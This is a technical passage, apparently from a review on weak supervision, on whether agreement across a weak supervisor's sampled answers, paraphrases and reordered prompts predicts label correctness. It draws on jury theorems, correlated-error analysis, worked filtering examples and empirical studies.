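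*Inv-Entropy* gives a mathematical reason to treat this variance as a warning. The correct answer doesn't depend on the wording, so any change in the answer across equivalent questions must come from the model. The paper shows this in a simplified setting in which questions are points in space and answers are numbers. It considers small random changes to the question, of typical size σ, that leave the true answer unchanged. The variance of the model's answers is then approximately

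σ² × |∇f|² × sin²θ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the model's answer, the direction in which the answer changes fastest, and θ is the angle between this gradient and the gradient of the true answer. A large variance means that the model responds to features of the question that shouldn't matter. But the variance can be small even when the answer is wrong. If a model's answers are always five too high, its gradient is the same as the true one, so θ and the variance are both 0.

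### Writing paraphrases

Developers usually have a language model write the paraphrases. Gao and colleagues got all the paraphrases in a single request, which asked ChatGPT to "suggest" a number of ways to rephrase the text. Paraphrases can expose a supervisor that relies on particular wording instead of the meaning of the question.

A paraphrase can fail by changing the question. If "When did the museum open?" becomes "When was the museum built?", a well-informed supervisor should give two different answers, and the developer may discard a correct label. A paraphrase that changes only the punctuation changes too little, and may keep whatever misled the supervisor.

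Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a procedure that guards against both:

1. Generate. GPT-4.1-mini writes several versions of the question, some with a different structure and some with a different tone.
2. Remove near-copies. A program keeps only versions whose word overlap with the original is below 80%.
3. Compare the questions. GPT-4.1-mini checks that each version asks for exactly the same information.
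4. Test entailment. A second model checks that the original entails the paraphrase and the paraphrase entails the original.

People reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and judged the two questions to have the same meaning in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The researchers then tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with settings meant to remove the randomness of sampling. In the worst case, 47% of the questions produced conflicting results across their paraphrases. Overall accuracy did not reflect much of this inconsistency. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 was right 9.1% of the time with the original wording, and the most common result across wordings was right 6.8% of the time, but the two results differed on 21.8% of the questions. For factual questions, the researchers compared only whether each answer was correct, incorrect or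 not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore counted as agreement, so the answers themselves may have varied more.

In 39 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the most common answer across paraphrases was correct less often than the answer to the original question. Flawed paraphrases may be part of the reason. On GSM8K, average accuracy across wordings was 3 to 6 points lower than with the original wording for every model. This could happen if a few percent of the paraphrases had changed the problem, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not alter their conclusions. A developer can limit the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question as the label and using the paraphrases only to score its reliability.

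### Dividing a fixed number of samples

Asking in more wordings normally means collecting more answers, which could improve a score by itself. Cox and colleagues therefore fixed the total at 6 or 12 answers per question and varied how they divided it between paraphrases and repeats. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine. GPT-3.5 answered at temperature 1, and the score was the total variance of its answers. The AUROC, averaged over five runs, was:

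| Answers | Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On both datasets, sampling one answer to each of six wordings separated right from wrong answers slightly better than sampling twelve answers to one wording. With six answers, most of the improvement on TriviaQA came from adding the second paraphrase, but with twelve, the score kept rising noticeably up to four paraphrases. Semantic entropy's score also rose, from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA and from 0.602 to 0.620 on Natural Questions, when the six answers came from six paraphrases instead of one.

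Accuracy did not fall when the researchers used paraphrases. Raising the temperature also improved the AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate.

The benefit depended on how the model had been trained. With 12 answers per question, changing from one paraphrase to six raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. For the version without chat training, the scores barely changed, from 0.875 to 0.881 and from 0.778 to 0.779. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model on human preferences makes it more sensitive to wording. If so, paraphrases are more useful when the supervisor is a chat model than when it is a plain pretrained model. However, the comparison covers only one pair of small models from 2023.

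### Paraphrases and smaller changes

The 2024 SPUQ experiments compared three ways of changing a prompt without changing the question's meaning:

- paraphrases;
- dummy tokens, such as extra spaces, line breaks or question marks before or after the question;
- system messages, which are general instructions to a chat model, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are a friendly assistant".

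SPUQ scores the answer to the original prompt by how similar the other answers are to it. A prompt that stays closer to the original counts for more, which limits the effect of bad paraphrases. With y₀ as the original answer, yᵢ as the answer to changed prompt i, s as a measure of similarity from 0 to 1 and wᵢ as the weight of the prompt, the score is

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

In the Jay-Z example, two of the four other answers match the original "No", so c is 0.5 with equal weights. GPT-3's probability for "No" was 0.92.

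Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four sets of questions. SPUQ reduced the expected calibration error by about half on average compared with the other methods they tried, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. When the models summarized news articles, using SPUQ instead of ordinary sampling lowered the error from 0.393 to 0.214 for GPT-3 and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. Paraphrasing had the lowest error of the three kinds of change in more than half of the tests. The benefit of adding prompts leveled off at about five. Cox and colleagues also found that paraphrases improved the score more than dummy tokens or system messages did.

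SPUQ could also raise the temperature, so these gains do not come from rewording alone. The team chose the temperature, the kind of change and the similarity measure using 30 questions with known answers. A developer without known answers would have to fix these settings in advance. Lowering all of an overconfident supervisor's scores can also reduce the calibration error without improving the ranking.

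### Paraphrase agreement as a confidence score

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, examined how well agreement across paraphrases reflects the chance that an answer is correct. They tested 29 language models on 7,731 facts, such as where a particular person died. For each fact, they wrote every candidate answer into a full statement and computed how probable the model found it. The most probable statement determined the model's answer. They repeated this with five ways of phrasing the statement, and compared several scores, including:

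- single-phrasing confidence, the probability of the answer under one phrasing;
- consistency, the share of the five phrasings that led to the chosen answer;
- average confidence, in which each phrasing that led to the chosen answer contributes its probability, the others contribute 0, and the total is divided by five.

Suppose a model answers Afghanistan under four of five phrasings, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and Iran under the fifth. The consistency of Afghanistan is 4/5, or 0.8, but its average confidence is 2.0/5, or 0.4. Average confidence is lower because it also accounts for the model's uncertainty under each phrasing.

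The researchers compared the scores by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always states a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.25. The results for four models of different strength were:

| Model | Accuracy | Single phrasing | Consistency | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
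| OPT, 125 million parameters | 15.6% | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 21.6% | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 51.0% | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.2% | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

Average confidence was the best score for all four models, while consistency was worse than the probability from a single phrasing for the two weakest. Weak models often gave the same wrong answer to several phrasings, which is what a developer has to worry about with a weak supervisor. Even average confidence was of little use for the smallest OPT model. Its Brier score was 0.130, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.156, the model's accuracy, would score about 0.132.

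Unlike ordinary labeling, the experiment used a fixed list of candidate answers and required access to the model's probabilities. It also took the final answer from the phrasing under which the model was least confident, not from a majority vote, so agreement on a majority answer might perform differently.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found that paraphrases gave a slightly worse ranking than repeats of the original question. They also tested a third approach, which leaves the question intact and places an unrelated but on-topic sentence before it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about an EP by the singer Rosalía. Their score, C3, compares the distribution of 30 answers to the original prompt with that of 30 answers to the extended prompts, and is high when the two are similar. The average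 AUROC over 16 models was:

| Test | Repeats | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Statistics questions | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Biographies | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

This conflicts with the results of Cox and colleagues, who found a clear benefit from paraphrases. The choice of models may explain some of the difference, since they used only GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. The baseline may also matter, because Wu and colleagues repeated the original question. When Cox and colleagues compared kinds of change, their baseline repeated a randomly chosen paraphrase, which could be less clear than the original. C3's success suggests that changing the context can help even when rewriting the question doesn't,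 perhaps because an added sentence is less likely to damage the question.

Paraphrases and repeats can also complement each other. *Inv-Entropy* combined each question with nine paraphrases and compared sampling one answer per wording with sampling several. With GPT-3.5, the additional answers raised the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.788 on TriviaQA and from 0.604 to 0.780 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The version with repeats used several times as many answers, so the comparison does not show that repeats work better than more paraphrases when the total number of answers is fixed.

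### The order of worked examples

Many prompts contain worked examples of the task. A program can create variants by shuffling these examples and leaving the question unchanged. This can reveal whether a supervisor gives an example more weight because of its position in the prompt. Unlike paraphrasing, shuffling does not require a model to rewrite anything and cannot accidentally change the question's meaning.

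The order of examples in a prompt once had a very large effect. According to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) found that the same examples could give close to the best known results in one order and nearly random results in another, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

Li and colleagues compared how the order and choice of examples affect accuracy. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set into ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 across different sets. Both effects were somewhat smaller for larger open models. These variations are modest compared with the early reports, but individual answers can change much more than overall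 accuracy, because a new order may correct some answers and spoil others.

*OptiSeq* (2025) shows such a change in a single task. A version of Llama 3 had to choose a sequence of software commands after seeing three examples. Three of the six possible example orders led to a correct sequence and three to a wrong one. The model gave the correct and wrong sequences similar probabilities, so its confidence under any one order would not have revealed the problem.

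Part of this sensitivity comes from how most language models process text. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) compared causal models, which process each token using only the text before it, with prefix models, which can use the whole prompt at once. Most current chat models are causal. A causal model processes the first example without using the later ones, so moving an example changes how the model represents it. The paper counted the different answers to each question across example orders and found that causal models varied more.

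Li and colleagues also found that, in classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 example orders was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the search needed about 250 questions with true answers, and the best order for one set of math problems was no better than average on another. Without true answers, a developer can only combine several orders.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, used a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They shuffled the examples into five orders, added up the probabilities that the model gave each label and chose the label with the highest total, but did not use the orders to estimate how reliable that label was. Direct tests of whether agreement across example orders predicts correctness are hard to find. The evidence from paraphrases suggests that it might, but the two kinds of change expose different weaknesses,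 so the paraphrase figures may not apply to example orders.

Reordering examples can't correct a fault that all orders share, such as a wrong answer in one of the examples. The method also requires examples in the prompt, but the supervisors in the main experiments by Burns and colleagues had learned their task through fine-tuning instead. The order of information can also matter. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrasing had little effect on its estimates, but that reordering equivalent information could change them noticeably.

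### The order of answer options

For a multiple-choice question, a program can shuffle the options and keep track of where each one went. Shuffling exposes a supervisor that prefers a position or a letter. Suppose a supervisor picks the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer. Rotating four options so that each comes first once will then produce four different answers, each with a vote share of 0.25.

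The program has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters. Otherwise, a model that always answers "A" would appear perfectly consistent, and one that always picks the correct option would appear inconsistent. Shuffling can also damage a question by changing the meaning of options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B".

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the effect on 48 questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in the sciences. The correct answer was originally A, B, C and D equally often. Ding collected 50 answers per question from each of two models under the original order, and 50 more under each of two random orders:

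| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same majority content in all orders | 35% | 56% |
| Majority accuracy, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority accuracy, shuffled orders | 29% | 39% |
| Share of majority answers that were "D" | about 16% | about 15% |

GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer changed with the order of the options on almost two thirds of the questions. Fifty samples under one order would not have revealed this, because the model's preference for certain positions affects every sample in the same way. Both models chose D less often than the expected 25%, whichever option it labelled. The figures are uncertain because there were only 48 questions. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy overlap, running from 35% to 65% under the original order and from 19% to 41% after shuffling.

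Some mistakes persist when the options are reordered. *Maya a1* (2026) examined a model that selects an option directly instead of writing an answer token by token. Most of the model's errors were the same in every order, so voting across about four orders per question raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%. Reordering changed the answer in 54% of cases on the third of questions where the model was least confident, and in 8% on the third where it was most confident. A developer with access to such confidence scores could save effort by reordering the options only for low-confidence questions, but would miss some unstable answers.

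### Biases that survive rewording

A change to the prompt can reveal a bias only if it affects what the bias depends on. Shuffling the options changes which answer is labelled "A", so a model that prefers "A" will choose different answers in different orders. Neither shuffling the options nor paraphrasing the question reveals a preference for the longest option, because the same option is still the longest. Similarly, a human reviewer who tends to believe confident writing will make the same mistake however the developer words the instructions.

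Errors can persist across every paraphrase and every order of options or examples when they come from a stable false belief, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, or from consistent use of the wrong formula for a type of physics problem. In another part of Ding's study, dozens of people wrote their own prompts for GPQA questions. For several questions, everyone who asked got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples, though Ding cautions that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer on record.

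## What agreement can and cannot reveal about the truth

The mathematical argument for trusting a majority is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict by voting. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives in modern form, concerns a choice between two answers and makes two assumptions:

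- each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2;
- the voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, it is 0.75 for 11 voters, 0.93 for 51 and 0.98 for 101 (List and Goodin, 2001, *Epistemic Democracy*). It rises because the share of votes for the right answer settles close to p in a large group. For the same reason, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong if p is below 1/2.

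List and Goodin extended the Condorcet jury theorem to more than two options. Voters then need only be more likely to choose the right answer than any one wrong answer, so their probability of being right can be far below 1/2. If they choose the right answer with a probability of 0.35 and four wrong ones with probabilities of 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the right answer wins among 51 voters 88% of the time. When the probabilities are nearly equal, accuracy rises slowly as voters are added. If the right answer has a probability of 0.26 and three wrong ones have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, even 1,001 voters pick the right one only 48% of the time.

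Across a set of questions, repeated samples from one weak supervisor do not meet the theorem's assumptions. If they did, a developer could make the labels as accurate as they wanted by drawing more samples.

### Samples of the same supervisor

On any one question, the samples are independent, because the program draws each from the same answer distribution. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) states that this independence holds once the prompt and the answer being checked are fixed. It does not hold across questions. Someone who learns that ten samples were wrong, without knowing the question, should conclude that this supervisor probably gets that question wrong, and expect the eleventh sample to be wrong too.

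Juries have the same problem when all jurors see the same evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind carries to a crime scene. Adding jurors can't correct the mistake, because they all see the same hair. In this model, the truth influences the votes only through the shared evidence, so the votes are independent given the evidence but not given the truth. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is normally below 1.

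Even a unanimous verdict has limited weight in this model. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases. A unanimous guilty vote then can't raise the probability of guilt above 90%, no matter how many jurors there are.

For a weak supervisor, the question's wording and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) take the place of the shared evidence. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to the supervisor, because Dietrich and List assume that each juror usually reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, whereas a model may usually give a wrong answer even when its training data supported the right one. Drawing more samples reveals the supervisor's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of the majority labels equals the share of questions on which the most likely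 answer is correct.

The wording of some papers obscures this limit. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the "true answer distribution", but that distribution is the model's own, not a distribution of correct answers. Similarly, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) derived bounds on how reliably a vote finds the model's most probable answer, according to the summary in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026).

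The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a general tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that voters do better than chance. Votes become independent only when we hold fixed every influence they share, but in some of the resulting situations the voters do worse than chance. For example, a supervisor may be right 70% of the time across all questions, where its samples are correlated, but only 5% of the time on one particular question, where its samples are independent.

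Majority voting over repeated samples can reduce accuracy. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is always right on 45% of them, but has only a 0.4 probability of being right on each of the rest. A single answer is right 67% of the time (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4). The majority of a very large number of samples is right only 45% of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the other 55% of questions. According to the encyclopedia, voting can't reduce accuracy if, for every margin, the supervisor's accuracy is above 1/2 by that margin on at least as many questions as it is below 1/2 by that margin. A developer without true answers can't check whether this condition holds.

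### The effective number of votes

One can express the correlation between samples as a loss of votes. Let p be the average accuracy of a single sample and p_q the probability that a sample is right on question q. The correlation between two samples of the same question is

r = variance of p_q across questions / p(1 − p)

It is 0 if the supervisor is equally likely to be right on every question, and 1 if it is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. The variance of the number of correct votes among n samples is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r), as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out. The last factor shows how much the correlation inflates the variance, and dividing n by it gives the effective number of votes:

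n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten samples with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. As the number of samples n increases, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 it never exceeds two.

| Samples | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

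The same paper approximates the accuracy of a majority vote from the accuracy of each vote, p, and the effective number of independent votes, n_eff, by treating the number of correct votes as normally distributed. With p = 0.7, the approximation gives 92% for ten independent votes. If the votes instead have a correlation of r = 0.5, it gives 72% for ten votes and 73% for an unlimited number.

Correlation between samples matters most when the votes are unanimous. If ten samples were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). But a supervisor can also reach 70% accuracy by always being right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the other 30%. All ten samples would then be wrong on 30% of the questions.

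Errors can be strongly correlated even between different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent voters. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers. Repeated samples from one supervisor have even more in common than these models do.

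### Why the answers cannot identify the truth

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a developer can calculate how far to trust a particular vote. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the winner leads by m votes, the probability that it is right is

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out the odd consequence that a vote of 507 to 493 deserves more trust than a vote of 12 to 0, because the formula uses the lead (14 versus 12) and not the vote share. With p = 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 99.7% in the first case and 99.2% in the second.

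This result depends on knowing p in advance. If a supervisor gives one answer 507 times in 1,000 samples, we would naturally conclude that its p on this question is about 0.5. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, therefore infer p from the vote instead. If a large group splits 60 to 40, each voter's chance of being right is about 0.6 if the majority is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, but the votes do not show whether the majority is right. When four options receive 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% of the votes, the chance is 0.4 if the winner is right and at most 0.3 otherwise.

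Li and Cai's argument about numerical answers extends to every score in the preceding sections. Suppose a supervisor is asked for the hottest planet in the solar system and answers Mercury with probability 0.9 and Venus with probability 0.1. The right answer is Venus. Imagine a second world in which Mercury is the hottest planet and the supervisor has the same answer distribution. Any given set of samples is as likely in one world as in the other, so any score computed from the answers, including vote share and semantic entropy, also has the same distribution in both. No rule that uses only the answers can keep the label "Mercury" in the second world and reject it in the first. More samples only give a more precise estimate of the 0.9 probability.

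Astronomy books in the second world may well name Mercury, and a model trained on them may well answer differently, but this is an assumption about how the supervisor came to its answers. A developer can have good reasons to accept it, such as the supervisor's record on similar questions with known answers. These reasons come from outside the answers being scored.

Zollo and colleagues give a formula that separates what repeated answers can measure from what they cannot. Let c be the confidence that a method assigns to a group of answers, S their average self-consistency and A the share that are correct. Then

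|A − c| ≤ |S − c| + |A − S|

The first term on the right is the difference between confidence and self-consistency. A developer can estimate it from repeated answers, and two per question are enough if there are many questions. The second term is the difference between self-consistency and accuracy, and estimating it requires true answers. If a supervisor repeats certain wrong answers with probability 0.95, the second term for those answers is 0.95, and more sampling can't reduce it.

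### When errors scatter

Most methods that rely on agreement assume, as self-consistency does, that right answers are concentrated and errors are scattered. If so, a supervisor doesn't need to be right most of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can work even when only 30% of the samples are right. For example, if the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong answers, the right answer is three times as likely as any of them.

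The assumption that errors differ between samples is plausible for slips on questions with many possible answers. In a long calculation, a model may drop a minus sign in one sample and miscopy a digit in another. These slips usually produce different numbers, so a wrong number is rarely the most common answer.

The assumption that errors scatter across many different answers is much less plausible when the errors come from a shared misconception. Suppose a car travels to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends more time at the lower speed. A supervisor that averages the two speeds will answer 50 every time, so its errors are concentrated on one number even though the question allows any number as an answer.

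Errors scatter less when a question has few options. On a true-or-false question, every mistake gives the same wrong answer. Chance agreement is also more common. If a supervisor guesses at random, at least nine of ten samples will agree about 2% of the time with two options and about 0.01% of the time with four. A strict agreement threshold therefore removes most random guesses, but not answers that the supervisor favors because of a superficial cue.

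Very high agreement can be a reason for suspicion. Goodin and Estlund say that people who generally trust voters' judgment will find a 70–30 majority more convincing than a 50.1–49.9 one. But the US Senate split 98% to 2% on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, and Goodin and Estlund find it hard to believe that politicians are 98% likely to be right about anything. They think it more plausible that the senators all relied on the same false account from President Johnson. A vote share of 0.98 from a weak supervisor could likewise reflect knowledge or a single source of error. Ding suggests that training on human feedback can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct.

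### A constructed example

A simple model shows how these conditions affect a filter. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 1,000 questions with four options each:

- on 700 known questions, it gives the right answer with a probability of 0.8;
- on 200 guessed questions, it gives all four answers with equal probability;
- on 100 misconceived questions, it gives one wrong answer with a probability of 0.95.

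The developer draws ten samples per question, uses the most frequent answer as the label and keeps it only if it has at least nine votes. The expected numbers are:

| Questions | Number | Right before filtering | Kept | Right among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 700 | 699 | 263 | 263 |
| Guessed | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Misconceived | 100 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 749 | 354 | 263 |

The filter discards almost two thirds of the labels without improving their accuracy, which is about 75% before filtering and 74% afterward. It removes the guesses, but also 62% of the labels on known questions, and it removes only 9% of the stable errors. This is because a right answer with a probability of 0.8 gets nine or ten votes in 38% of cases, while a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 does so in 91%.

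Some disagreement is normal even when the majority is right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases.

More samples make the filter worse if the developer keeps the 90% threshold:

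| Samples per question | Labels kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 354 | 74% |
| 20 | 237 | 61% |
| 50 | 130 | 26% |
| 100 | 103 | 4% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0% |

As the number of samples grows, the favorite answer's vote share approaches its probability. That probability is 0.8 on the known questions, below the threshold, and 0.95 on the misconceived ones, above it. With unlimited samples, only the stable errors would pass the threshold. Using only ten samples helped because some right answers passed by luck.

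A lower threshold would work better here. If the developer keeps labels with at least six of ten votes, nearly all the known questions pass, so 86% of the kept labels are right. But the developer would need true answers to discover this.

A measure of the overall ranking can also hide errors among the highest-ranked labels. With unlimited samples, the 100 labels with the highest vote shares are all wrong, yet the vote share still has an AUROC of 0.58, slightly better than chance, because it ranks the known questions above the guessed ones.

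Different assumptions make the same filter useful. The next table keeps the numbers of questions and the rule of nine votes out of ten, but changes how strongly the supervisor prefers its favorite answer:

| Right answer on known questions | Wrong answer on misconceived questions | Labels kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 354 | 74% |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 780 | 88% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 268 | 98% |
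| 0.98 | 0.60 | 693 | 99% |

In the second row, the supervisor is more consistent on questions it can answer correctly, so the filter keeps most of the right labels and discards the guesses. However, the stable errors still pass, and with unlimited samples the share of right labels would be 87.5%. In the third row, the supervisor's answers to the misconceived questions vary, because some of its probability is spread over the other options. Nine votes for the wrong answer are therefore rare, and the filter works very well.

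In all four cases, about 75% of the majority labels are right before filtering. Whether the filter helps therefore depends on whether the supervisor is more consistent when it is right than when it is wrong, rather than on its accuracy. A developer can see from the vote shares that the most common answer has a share of 0.95 on some questions and 0.8 on others, but not which of these answers are correct.

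### What prompt variants add

Rewording the question can help when a wrong answer depends on the wording. Suppose this is true of 50 of the 100 misconceived questions in the original example. On these, the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability 0.95 under half of the wordings and the right answer with probability 0.8 under the other half. The developer now asks each question in ten wordings, five of each kind, and collects one answer per wording.

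On these 50 questions, almost no answer gets nine votes, so the filter removes nearly all of them. On the other 50 misconceived questions, the most common answer is the same wrong one under every wording, and about 46 of their labels pass the filter. If the paraphrases do not affect the known questions, the share of right labels rises from 74% to 85%. It would rise to 97% if 90 of the 100 errors depended on the wording, and stay at 74% if none did.

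Variants can also change which answer wins. Suppose a supervisor picks the first of four options with a probability of 0.6, regardless of its content. The rest of the time, the order has no effect, and it picks the right answer with a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one with a probability of 0.1. If a wrong option comes first, that option has a probability of 0.64 and the right one 0.28, so more samples of this prompt make that wrong answer more likely to win the vote. If the developer rotates the options so that each comes first equally often, the preference for the first position adds 0.15 to every option's average probability. The right answer then has an average probability of 0.43 and each wrong one 0.19.

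The rotation works because it spreads the position bias evenly over the options. If the supervisor's underlying preference were for a wrong answer, the same rotation would give that answer 0.43, and more orders would give the same result. In Dietrich and List's terms, a prompt variant changes part of the evidence that the samples share, but the model's weights stay the same. Sampling across many variants therefore shows which answer the supervisor favors on average across them, and that answer may be false.

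Some shared errors do not depend much on the prompt. Kohli tried three prompts and two temperatures, and the nine models were still worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

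## How well agreement has predicted correctness

When researchers test a supervisor on questions with known answers, they usually find that its consistent answers are correct more often than its inconsistent ones. The difference ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, and even consistent answers can be wrong, so agreement cannot prove that a label is right.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

Ding analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. For each question, a student sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA, which gives four options for each, and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

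Ding then compared the vote share with whether the majority answer was correct, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 0 if higher vote shares do not go with correct answers, and it rises as the link becomes stronger. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Six of the twelve were:

| Model | Test | Average vote share | Majority correct | Rank correlation |
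|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

These correlations can be converted to the AUROC scale that most other studies use. If a share p of the majority answers is correct and no two vote shares are equal, then

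rank correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

The lowest correlation, 0.20, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, 0.59, to about 0.87. The true values are somewhat lower because many questions had equal vote shares.

A developer who filters labels also needs to know how many of the surviving labels are correct. Keeping only the majority answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 would have had these effects on GPQA:

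| Model | Labels kept | Correct before filtering | Correct among kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most, but their agreement was the least useful for predicting correctness. The model reached a vote share of 0.8 on 77% of the entries and was wrong on 48% of those (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Discarding the other 23% of its labels would have raised accuracy by only about four percentage points.

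On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who asked GPT-4.1 got a wrong majority answer with a vote share of at least 0.8. The differences between the students' prompts did not expose these errors, but on average only two or three students asked each question.

The study is limited because the students' prompts differed in quality and nobody recorded which version of each model they had used. Both tests are also very hard, and a few GPQA questions may have the wrong answer on record. The shuffling test showed that part of the agreement on GPQA depends on the order of the options. Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with known versions, a single prompt, 48 questions and 20 samples. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average vote share, 0.89 against 0.82, although both models were right 48% of the time. The correlations, 0.35 and 0.41, were too close to tell apart with so few questions.

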